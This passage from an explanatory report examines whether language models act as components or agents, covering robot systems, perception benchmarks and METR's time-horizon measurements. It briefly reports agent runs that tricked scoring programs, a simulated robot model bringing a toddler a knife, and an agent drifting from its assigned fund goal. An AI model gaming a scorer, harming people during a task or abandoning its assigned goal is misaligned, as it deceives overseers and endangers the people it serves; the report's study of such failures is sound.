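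*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, a 2023 paper by Theodore Sumers, Shunyu Yao and colleagues, takes a middle position. It borrows from programs such as Soar, which researchers had used since the 1980s to try to model the whole mind. The design puts a language model at the center and connects it to a working memory for the current task and long-term stores for experiences, facts and skills. The agent can act on the outside world or on itself, by reasoning, looking something up in memory or storing what it has learned. In each cycle it proposes some actions, evaluates them and selects one. The language model is a part of this agent too, but it may propose, evaluate and select the actions, which a sense organ doesn't do.

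### One network instead of many parts

The best-known argument against building minds from hand-designed parts is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argues that over seventy years of AI research, researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their systems. This helped for a while, until a more general method that could use more computing power overtook it. Chess programs full of human strategy lost to programs that searched deeply, and speech recognisers built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract lost to statistical ones. On this reading, a diagram with six boxes is another case of researchers building in their own idea of how thinking works.

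That worry is fair for the configurator but applies less well to the rest of LeCun's plan. Sutton names search and learning as the methods that keep improving with more computing power, and LeCun's agent uses search to plan and learns nearly all of its modules. Sutton doesn't regard language models as the winners, either. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he objected that they learn from what people wrote and not from the results of their own actions.

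Later developments better support the idea that single networks absorb separate parts. ChatGPT's first voice mode used three models in a row. One turned speech into text, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a reply, and a third model read it aloud. The middle model received no information about tone of voice or a second speaker, because the first model had discarded it. In May 2024, OpenAI replaced the chain with GPT-4o, a single network that takes in and produces sound. The drawback that Sublime saw in fixed encoders was a practical problem, and training everything together avoided it.

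World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a similar step for three-dimensional space. Atlas is a single network for text, images, video and 3D scenes, and World Labs reports that it reconstructs scenes better than the best models built only for reconstruction.

But a network that absorbs speech recognition performs another perceptual task. The component view is mainly about planning and prediction, so it matters more whether language models do those.

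LeCun flatly rejects the idea that today's models could be the senses of a future agent. One of his reasons, reported in Shaastra's *The future of AI is not LLMs* (2024), is that a language model puts its input through a fixed number of steps, whereas reasoning should take longer on harder problems and search among possible answers. But the number of steps is fixed for each token, so a model that writes 10,000 tokens before it acts does roughly a thousand times as much computation as one that writes ten. In the more recent interview, LeCun grants that written reasoning gets models closer to actual reasoning but calls it very inefficient, which is a much weaker objection than saying that models can't search.

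LeCun also told Gamble, whose firm has invested in AMI, that language models are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions. Taken literally, this is no longer true, since Astra's own programs predicted the effects of its moves in ARC-AGI-3. LeCun makes an exception for mathematics and code, where he thinks reasoning is mostly handling symbols, and a game on a small grid may fall under that exception. His claim could still hold for physical tasks such as folding laundry.

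Studies have found mixed evidence that models form reliable internal pictures of what they are trained on. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network of the same general type only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They found that it had formed an internal picture of the board, and when they edited the picture, its moves changed to match. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a similar network on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxis. It learned a great deal about routes but did not learn a dependable map. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026) reports that the network gave sensible routes from one place to another but did badly once it had to make a detour.

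Both networks were small and trained on a single kind of data, so neither result settles much about a model like Astra. But they show why good answers are weak evidence of a good world model, and why it helps to test a model in changed situations. 蒋 also quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who complains that "world model" has come to stand for everything that current AI lacks. Some language models have a world model for some settings, if the term only means an ability to predict the results of an action. If it means a faithful simulation of the physical world, nobody, including AMI, has built one yet.

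### Telling a component from an agent

If a model is a mere component, another part of the system should set its task. Engineers should be able to swap it for a similar part without changing the system's goal. The model also shouldn't choose what it observes, just as an eye doesn't decide where its owner looks.

RoboJEPA, a robot system from Meta, uses an image encoder as its senses. The encoder turns camera images into numbers. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) kept it frozen and trained a separate predictor on its output. A planner then looks for actions that should bring the scene closer to a goal image. The encoder has no part in setting the goal or picking an action.

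| Part | Does another part set its task? | Can engineers swap it? | Does it choose what to observe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image encoder in RoboJEPA | Yes | Yes, at some cost | No |
| Language model inside a travel company's booking program | Yes | Yes | No |
| Language model running the Lisbon booking agent | A person sets the goal, and the model sets the steps | Yes | Yes, by opening pages |
| Language model playing ARC-AGI-3 | Partly, since it has to work out what counts as winning | Yes, with very different scores | Yes, through its moves |

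Swapping is the least useful of the three tests because it doesn't separate components from agents. Every part in the table can be swapped, but so can a hotel manager, who is an agent. The test is also unclear for encoders, because the rest of the system can depend heavily on which encoder it has. Zholus and colleagues found that their predictor improved steadily with size when they used V-JEPA 2.1 as the encoder, but not when they used the earlier V-JEPA 2.

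The cases differ much more clearly in whether the model chooses what to observe. The model in the booking program receives one sentence and converts it, which fits the comparison to the senses. The booking agent's model opens a page to check whether the flight is full. It chooses what to observe based on its plans, which would be the actor's job in LeCun's design.

Swapping the model is more informative if engineers do it in the middle of a task. If the goal and the plan don't change, they were held somewhere outside the old model. Menon and colleagues came close to such a test when they handed newer models an investment fund that had drifted from its assigned goal. Where the new model kept drifting, the text it inherited was partly steering the system. GPT-5.1 returned to the assigned goal, so in its case the model was steering.

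## What part do language models play in robots and systems of several models?

A robot has to see, decide what to do and move, and its engineers choose which program does each job. So far, they have mostly used the language model as the planner and left much of the seeing, and most of the moving, to other networks. This is the opposite of what we would expect if language models were an agent's senses and something else had to do the planning.

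### Planners with little or no sight

An early example is SayCan, a Google system that Ahn, Brohan and colleagues described in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022). A wheeled robot with one arm had a list of short skills, such as finding a sponge or going to the table. The system gave each skill a score,

P(the skill is a useful next step) × P(the skill would succeed now),

and carried out the skill with the highest one. The language model supplied the first probability from the wording of the instruction. Networks that had learned from the robot's own attempts estimated the second from its camera images.

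Suppose someone says they have spilled a drink. The language model might give 0.4 to picking up a sponge and 0.3 to finding one. If no sponge is in view, picking one up might have a 0.1 chance of success and finding one a 0.9 chance. Multiplying the two numbers for each action gives scores of 0.04 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge. On 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a suitable plan 84% of the time and completed the task 74% of the time.

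SayCan's language model planned without receiving any images. The planning was fairly easy because people had already written the list of skills, and the model only had to rank them.

PaLM-E, a 2023 model by Driess, Xia and colleagues at Google, took both images and text as input. An encoder turned each camera image into a series of vectors, which the language model received in the same sequence as the words of the instruction. The language model then wrote the next step in plain language, and a separate network moved the robot's arm. Because the model received new images during the task, it could change the plan if someone moved the target object.

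HuggingGPT, by Shen, Song and colleagues (2023), used a similar division of labour without a robot. ChatGPT broke a request into smaller tasks and chose a specialised model for each, using the descriptions on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. If a user asked for a spoken description of a photograph, one model would describe the picture and another would read the description aloud. ChatGPT then combined the results into an answer.

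### A slow planner and a fast controller

Most newer robot systems contain a vision-language-action model, or VLA, a network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. RT-2, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, did this by treating movements as text. It divided the range of each movement into 256 steps and wrote an action as a short row of numbers. If an arm could move up to 10 cm left or right at a time, each step would be about 0.8 mm. The network could then predict the next movement the same way it predicted the next word.

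VLAs need recordings of robots at work, which are much scarcer than text. A roboticist interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* explains that a person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times, and the model learns from the recordings. Cameras and more demonstrations turned out to be enough for tasks like inserting a key, which he had expected to require a sense of force. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) introduced a way to get more use out of such recordings by training one model on data from several kinds of robot.

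A VLA is good at the next few seconds of movement but needs help with long jobs. Many humanoid robots therefore use two models, as SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) explains. A reasoning model makes a plan, and a VLA turns each part of it into low-level commands. According to Byrne and Xia's *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* (2025), the reasoning model in Google's version also estimates how much of the job is done, can search the web, and calls the VLA like any other tool. This is the same agent loop that a browser agent uses, applied to a robot arm.

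The reason for the split is speed. A large model may need several seconds to reason about which drawer to open, but a hand has to tighten its grip on a slipping glass almost at once. Both models receive images, so the split isn't between seeing and planning. By the previous section's tests, the VLA is the clearer case of a component, because the reasoning model sets its task.

### Car parts at Mercedes-Benz

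Google DeepMind announced its latest VLA, Gemini Robotics 2.5, on 10 November 2026. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) calls it the company's most capable VLA. The company tested it on more than 200 tasks, including serving food with tongs and tying a bow on a gift box. Depending on the type of task, its success rate was 30% to 100% higher in relative terms than the earlier model's, and it worked 20% to 30% faster.

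Success rates on some individual tasks rose much more than that. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports increases from 0% to 93% for closing the lid of a toolbox, from 29% to 75% for taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table, and from 0% to only 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

In the best-known result, Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid robot sorted metal brackets at two working Mercedes-Benz plants, in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. It took the brackets from bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the production line needed them, and it succeeded 96% of the time. Two models shared the work, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). Gemini Robotics ER, the reasoning model, kept track of the whole job, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands.

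Google did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long the trial lasted or whether the robot kept up with the line. If the 96% success rate refers to individual brackets and errors were independent, the robot would fill a container of ten without a mistake only about 66% of the time.

The trial was also narrow. The robot had one job, and Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, credited a few weeks of extra training for much of its performance, as 宋子乔 (2026) reports in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*. He said performance dropped only slightly when the robot moved to the real line. That is encouraging because robots often do worse outside the laboratory.

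Multi-fingered hands are still a weak point. The previous version, Gemini Robotics 2, unscrewed a light bulb with one in 92% of attempts but installed a bulb in only 36%, according to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. With simple grippers, it had an 89.6% success rate on precise insertion tasks.

### A general model in control of a humanoid

Gemini Robotics 2.5 is a model built for robots. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tested whether general language models could do the job instead. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes the test, which used a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model worked in a harness like those programmers use for coding agents.

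The ten tasks included playing a melody on a toy piano, finding and playing a checkmate, pouring water through a coffee filter and loading a dishwasher. For each task, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting, layouts and task details.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra had perfect results on the piano, on an abacus and on fitting a part to a cart on a conveyor. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode without knocking a package out of place. If those all count as successes, four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes, and it succeeded in only 21 of 60 episodes on the other six tasks. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and only five dishes reached the dishwasher rack in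 90 episodes across all the models.

The models were good at working out a sum or a melody and pressing the right thing, but bad at handling loose cloth and plates. This was also a simulation, where dropping a plate breaks nothing.

Results like these depend heavily on how engineers connect the model to the robot. Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they controlled the joints directly, but completed real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a controller that could already move the robot. If a humanoid walks well under a language model, such a controller may be keeping it balanced.

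Reducing the model to a planner doesn't always help. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on a real two-armed robot. When Astra used camera images and directed the movements itself, it succeeded in 90% of attempts at a test of selecting the right object, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When it could only choose ready-made motions from written descriptions, much as in SayCan, it succeeded in 25% of attempts at an easier test. The results come from a company that sells AI data and testing, and they cover a few fixed set-ups, but they suggest that a model plans movements better when it can see what it is doing.

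| System | What perceives? | What plans? | What acts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SayCan | Separate networks | Language model, from a fixed list | Separate networks |
| PaLM-E | Language model with an image encoder | Language model | Separate networks |
| HuggingGPT | Specialised models | Language model | Specialised models |
| Mercedes-Benz trial | Reasoning model and VLA | Reasoning model | VLA |
| Simulated humanoid | Language model | Language model | Language model, through code and commands |

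The language model is a planner in every row. In the newer systems it is also one of the senses.

The gap between how well dedicated robot models and general models move is changing quickly. In October 2026, four leading general models took part in RoboColiseum, a set of simulated robot tests. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that they beat dedicated models at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a dedicated model called Paimon on tasks such as opening doors and pouring. A month later, Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranked two language models above every dedicated model in its index of robot tests. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tests and models differ. Playground adds that robots are still slow.

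General models are slow partly because they reason between movements. In one RoboColiseum test, a run took 32.5 minutes on average. When the testers stopped telling the model how far each movement had missed its target, the average rose to 58 minutes and the success rate fell from 90% to 80%. In another test, a model recognised a cooking pot but didn't work out how to hold it, and gripped it badly. Once the instructions mentioned the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands.

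### How well do the models see?

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found, roughly, that language models do badly on simple questions about pictures and well on puzzles that require working something out. This is the opposite of what we would expect if they could perceive well but couldn't plan.

The exam has 544 questions that are meant to be easy for people, and 316 of them include an image. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, and those in a family differ in their details but share the same logic and difficulty. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models without tools and had each model answer every question six times.

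The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. A stricter score estimates the probability that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 times in a row. If a model gets c out of six attempts right on one question, the probability that four attempts picked from those six are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. With five right out of six, that is 5/15, or one third, so one slip costs the family two thirds of its score. On this measure the same five models averaged 85.8%, and GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92.4%.

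Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Most involved misjudging a position, direction or path, or miscounting objects. An AI model assigned the causes, but a second model from another company put the share at 72%. Since 58% of the questions include an image, we would expect a large share of visual errors anyway, but not quite as large as 73%.

Kelly and colleagues ran Gemini 4 Carbon at low and high reasoning effort. With high effort, its strict score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on families of mathematical and rule-following questions, and only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. A model can check its arithmetic by writing it out, but if it has misread the picture, further reasoning starts from the same mistake.

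People showed the opposite pattern, answering the visual candidate questions most accurately and those on mathematics and logic least accurately.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a group of earlier models had failed, so the exam overstates how often models fail in everyday use. Individual human testers correctly answered 90.8% of the questions they saw, which is below the best models' single-try scores, and nobody tested whether people could get 16 in a row right. *HumanSightBench* (2026) avoided part of the selection problem by establishing, independently of how models performed, that people could solve its 2,876 visual questions. It also found consistent weaknesses in models.

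Letting a model act can make up for some of this. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) compares models with and without an agent loop on 387 visual tasks. With the loop, errors about which way something was facing fell from 117 to 93, and errors about size, distance or fit fell from 137 to 105. But models with the loop still mistook things that only overlapped in a picture for things lined up in space 101 times, compared with 102 without it.

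A model can also make bad decisions because it misperceives its surroundings, even when it would otherwise decide well. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) gave five Claude models the same everyday situations in writing and through a simulated robot. In writing, the models nearly always behaved safely. With the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and the small model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so that rate is weak evidence about normal use.

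On short problems, present models reason more reliably than they see, so it is hard to argue that they serve as a system's senses and lack only a planner. The component view may still hold in a different form. LeCun's main objection is that language models can't predict the physical consequences of actions, and the examples of the laundry, the dishes and the cooking pot fit that objection fairly well. Performance on short puzzles is also weak evidence of whether a model can plan for weeks.

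### Models that direct other models

A language model can also direct copies of itself, as the coordinating agent in Arcgentica did on ARC-AGI-3. A copy that chooses its own steps is both an agent within its part of the job and a component of the whole system. Splitting a job this way works best when the parts don't depend on one another, such as when each copy searches a different section of a database.

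Extra copies of a model are less useful for catching mistakes that every copy makes. In Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of questions correctly on one try. Given four tries, it got at least one right answer on 97.9%, because it failed the same few questions nearly every time. Using different models helps only if they fail on different questions, and 15 of the 18 models tested failed the same version of a spatial problem.

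In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents working together had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. If all the agents ran the whole time, they worked about 20,000 hours in total, roughly as many as one person works in ten years. The system resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses that biologists have adapted for editing genes. The function of the enzymes was still unknown in early October.

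The discovery soon led to a dispute, which CNN covered in *Anthropic's "Claude-led" CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026). Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested.

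How to classify the 950 agents depends on how much guidance people gave them. They were closer to a very fast search tool if biologists told them which kind of enzyme to look for and then picked out the interesting result. If the agents made those choices themselves, they did much of the planning of a research project. According to The New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026), Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them. That statement addresses the suspicion of copying, but not how much of the search people directed.

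## How long a task can an AI system complete on its own?

The 950 Claude agents that searched DNA databases may have done 20,000 hours of work in total, but a search is easy to divide, so this doesn't show that an AI system can complete a 20,000-hour task. Debugging a large program is harder to divide, because each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures how long a task of this kind a system can complete alone.

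METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task the system completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. A task's length is the time a human expert needs for it. On software tasks, the 50% horizon of leading models rose from about four minutes in early 2023 to about 12 hours in early 2026. This is evidence against some versions of the tool view, which imply that language models can do useful work only under constant guidance, because their time horizons should then have stayed short. But the figure is easy to misread, and it is a poor guide to work that differs from METR's tests.

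### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each one comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result. Typical instructions are to implement a certain function or train a certain classifier. METR then does three things:

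1. It times people. METR pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long (the square root of 1 × 4).
2. It runs the AI. METR puts the model in a harness and runs it six times on each task, with a limit on tokens and time. Reviewers look for runs that tricked the scoring program and correct their scores.
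3. It fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the formula for the curve. If p is the probability of success and t is the human time, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t).

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of success, which are 4 when a model succeeds 80% of the time and 1 when it succeeds half the time. The number α is higher for more capable models, and β determines how fast the odds fall as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of the time, doubling a task's length always divides the odds by the same factor, whether the task grows from 10 minutes to 20 or from 10 hours to 20. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

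### What the hours refer to

The hours in a time horizon measure how difficult a task is for people. METR rejects the common reading that an agent with a 12-hour horizon can run for 12 hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. They often write a program in one go where a person would revise it repeatedly, and they have to look up less. An agent can also run for a long time without having a long horizon. Feng and colleagues imagined a calculator agent that runs all day, but a person could do each of its sums in seconds.

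A task's measured length also depends on whether the work can be split among people. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one.

METR's tasks are self-contained, so the people it times for comparison are new to the project. If a fault takes a newcomer two hours to fix, METR would call it a two-hour task, even though someone who has maintained the program for years might fix it in 20 minutes. METR therefore thinks its times probably overestimate how long experts take at their own jobs.

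Horizons also depend heavily on the subject. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields but very different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests models on 108 everyday computer tasks. Two people estimated how long each task would take a human, and a task counted as complete only if the model passed every checkpoint. GPT-5.5 completed 24% of the shortest tasks, those under 45 minutes, 16.7% of those between 1.5 and about 2.25 hours, and none of the 17 longest, which ran from about 2.7 to 6 hours. By contrast, the older GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of more than two hours on METR's software tasks.

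### Claude Opus 4.6 as an example

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, at about 12 hours, but the reported 80% horizon was about 70 minutes.

Those two numbers determine the curve. Twelve hours is about ten times 70 minutes, or 3.4 doublings, and over that range the odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:1. Each doubling therefore divides the odds by about 1.5 (1.5^3.4 ≈ 4). A 40-hour task is 1.7 doublings longer than a 12-hour one, so the odds halve again to about 1:2, a success rate of about 33%.

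The same model has a one-in-three chance of completing a task that takes a person a week of work, but it fails one in five tasks that take little more than an hour. A human programmer who completed a third of all week-long projects would hardly ever fail at an hour-long task.

The gap matters to anyone deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised. An employer who can easily check the result may accept a 50% success rate, but one who can't needs closer to 99%. The curve above reaches 99% at about 20 seconds. That number shouldn't be taken literally, because METR doesn't report 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result a lot. Still, 12 hours is clearly not the length of task that an agent can be trusted to get right.

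### Do agents have a half-life?

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simpler curve in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, recounts the idea and what became of it. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human time, its success rate halves over every fixed stretch, just as a radioactive substance loses half its atoms in every half-life. With a half-life of h, the chance of success on a task of length t is

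p = 2^(−t/h).

This described METR's early data well, and it makes intuitive sense because a longer job offers more opportunities for a fatal mistake. But with a half-life of 12 hours, the 80% horizon would be 12 × log₂(1.25), or about 3.9 hours, more than three times the figure reported for Opus 4.6.

| Task length | Curve through Opus 4.6's two horizons | Half-life of 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 70 minutes | 80% | 93% |
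| 3.9 hours | 66% | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% | 25% |
| 40 hours | 33% | 10% |

The half-life model overestimates agents' success on short tasks and greatly underestimates it on long ones. Ord abandoned it in 2026 after other analysts fitted more flexible curves. Ord wrote that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate / half-life" and that their risk of failure falls as a task goes on. If so, an agent that has worked for ten hours without failing should be less likely to fail in the eleventh hour than in the first, perhaps because it has understood the problem by then.

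Zhao shows that the curve can't establish this, because some tasks may simply be harder than others of the same length. Suppose that half of all tasks are hard for an agent, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 100 hours. The agent succeeds at about 75% of one-hour tasks, 47% of ten-hour tasks and 44% of 20-hour tasks. The risk of failure is constant within each task, yet the success rate drops steeply and then levels off, as it could if the risk fell over time. It levels off because the agent fails nearly all the hard tasks that take ten hours or more, so almost all its successes at those lengths are on easy tasks.

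If the 80% horizon on a curve of METR's type is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, the curve is compatible with a risk of failure that falls, stays constant or even rises during a task. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is about a tenth of its 50% horizon, so its curve leaves all three possible.

Running an agent several times on the same task shows how consistent it is. METR reports that GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's original set of tasks. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With an even chance of success on every run, all six runs would have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks (2 × 1/64).

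A 50% success rate therefore mostly reflects which tasks GPT-5 could do, and much less its luck on any one of them. So retrying after a failure helps less than a user might expect. If every attempt had an even chance, six attempts would almost guarantee a success. But in METR's results, repeated attempts would at best have solved about two thirds of the tasks, and the user would still have had to recognise the good attempt. For the same reason, a company that needs the same kind of report every week may find that an agent nearly always gets it right, although it fails most other jobs of that length.

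Zhao cites a calculation by Merlet Echavarría in which requiring four successes in a row makes the 50% horizon about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, on average across models. The horizon would be four times shorter if all tasks of the same length were equally hard and agents had a half-life, meaning a constant chance of failing per unit of time. It wouldn't get shorter at all if every task were either always solved or never solved. The calculation therefore suggests that actual performance lies between these two cases.

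### Small errors over many steps

A 2025 paper by Sinha and colleagues looks at long tasks from another direction, by counting steps. If every step has to be right and each one succeeds with probability p, then n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. The number of steps an agent can complete with even odds is

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p).

At 99% accuracy per step, this gives about 69 steps, and at 99.9% it gives about 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point makes the run ten times longer.

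Raising a system's success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% can barely change its score on a short test. Its success rate on a five-step problem rises from 95% to 99.5%, which can make the test seem no longer useful, while its success rate on a 500-step job rises from less than 1% to 61%. Time horizons could therefore keep growing exponentially even while scores on short tests seem to level off. Halving the error rate per step at regular intervals would be enough, since each halving roughly doubles the number of steps a system can complete at a given overall success rate.

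Real agents don't have to get every step right. The Lisbon booking agent can select the wrong airport, notice this on the next page and go back. If an agent makes an error on 1% of its steps but catches and repairs nine out of ten, only 0.1% of its steps do lasting damage, and it gets the same tenfold gain as an agent that makes a tenth as many errors. The agent loop matters so much for long tasks partly because a model that writes a whole plan without seeing any results has to get every step right.

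The formula also assumes that a step is equally hard wherever it occurs. Zhao tested this with two open-weight reasoning models from different families, using an artificial task in which a program could check each step. Zhao gave each model a short version of a problem and a version with twice as many steps, then compared accuracy on the opening steps that both versions shared. In all four experiments, making the problem longer lowered accuracy on those steps.

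Much of the effect seemed to come from the amount of material in the prompt, because the longer version also gave the model longer lists to work from. The longer lists were the largest single cause of the loss in both models, though they explained only about half of it in the second. When Zhao kept the lists the same and only asked for more steps, the first model's accuracy hardly changed, but the second model's still fell. The effect of the lists fits Anthropic's warning that accuracy falls as the context window fills up, and suggests that good memory management could recover some of the loss. However, these were small synthetic problems, so the effect could be quite different in size for a leading model working on real software.

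### How fast have horizons grown?

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, revised the estimates with a larger set of tasks.

| Period | Doubling time, original 170 tasks | Doubling time, revised 228 tasks | Growth per year at the revised rate |
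|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

Growth seems to have accelerated, but the shorter periods contain fewer models, and METR gives no confidence interval for the period since 2024. The revised figure for the whole period also relies on old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR didn't retest.

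With the revised tasks, the 50% horizon was 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 model, one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about three and a half hours for GPT-5, just over five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The horizon grew about twelvefold from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, which were released roughly a year apart.

The speed of progress surprised even people who study these trends closely. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a low estimate of 15 and a high estimate of 40. By early March, Cotra thought this was much too conservative, since Opus 4.6 had already covered half the distance. Around the same time, agents had produced a web browser and a C compiler, which would take people weeks or months to write. The results were imperfect, but they show that agents can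 sometimes get far beyond their measured horizon when the specification is very precise.

### How reliable are the estimates?

The estimates have become less precise as models have improved. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has many short tasks but few long ones, so when a model solves nearly all the tasks, the results give little information about how long a task would have to be before the model started to fail.

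Human data is weakest for the longest tasks. The revised set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them, and the other lengths are estimates. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

The choice of tasks also affects the measured horizon. Moving to the revised set raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, and METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty. Changing the testing software, or harness, had less effect. When METR did so in January, only two of five models scored significantly differently on the original tasks, and both did a little worse. The effect was small compared with the ARC-AGI-3 results, perhaps because neither harness deleted anything important.

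*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines METR's data on how long people take to complete the tasks. METR averages the times of successful attempts and treats the result as exact, even if only a few people tried. It also ignores failed attempts, although a task that half the professionals fail is presumably harder than the successful times suggest. Taking failures into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's testers happened to be unusually fast or slow, by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3.

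The trend held up much better than the individual horizons. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that doubles every horizon leaves the growth rate unchanged. METR could have distorted the trend by giving its harder tasks to more skilled people, but ErnestScribbler needed more data to check this.

Nguyen and Fithian raise a different problem, which is that doubling the time a task takes a human doesn't always make it harder for an AI by the same amount. They estimated each task's difficulty from the successes and failures of 26 models. Difficulty rose steadily with human time over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth after GPT-4 came from horizons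 passing through the 2-to-30-minute range. The later growth is harder to explain this way, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was already past 30 minutes.

METR published new results on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgment than at coding.

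Longer tasks are essential because extrapolations differ so much. If the best horizon grew from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in early February at each of the three revised doubling times, it would reach about 33, 55 or 113 hours on 20 November. Uncertainty in the 12-hour figure widens that range further.

### What OpenAI and Google found in their own work

AI companies have begun to measure how agents perform on their employees' real work, with very different results. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed.

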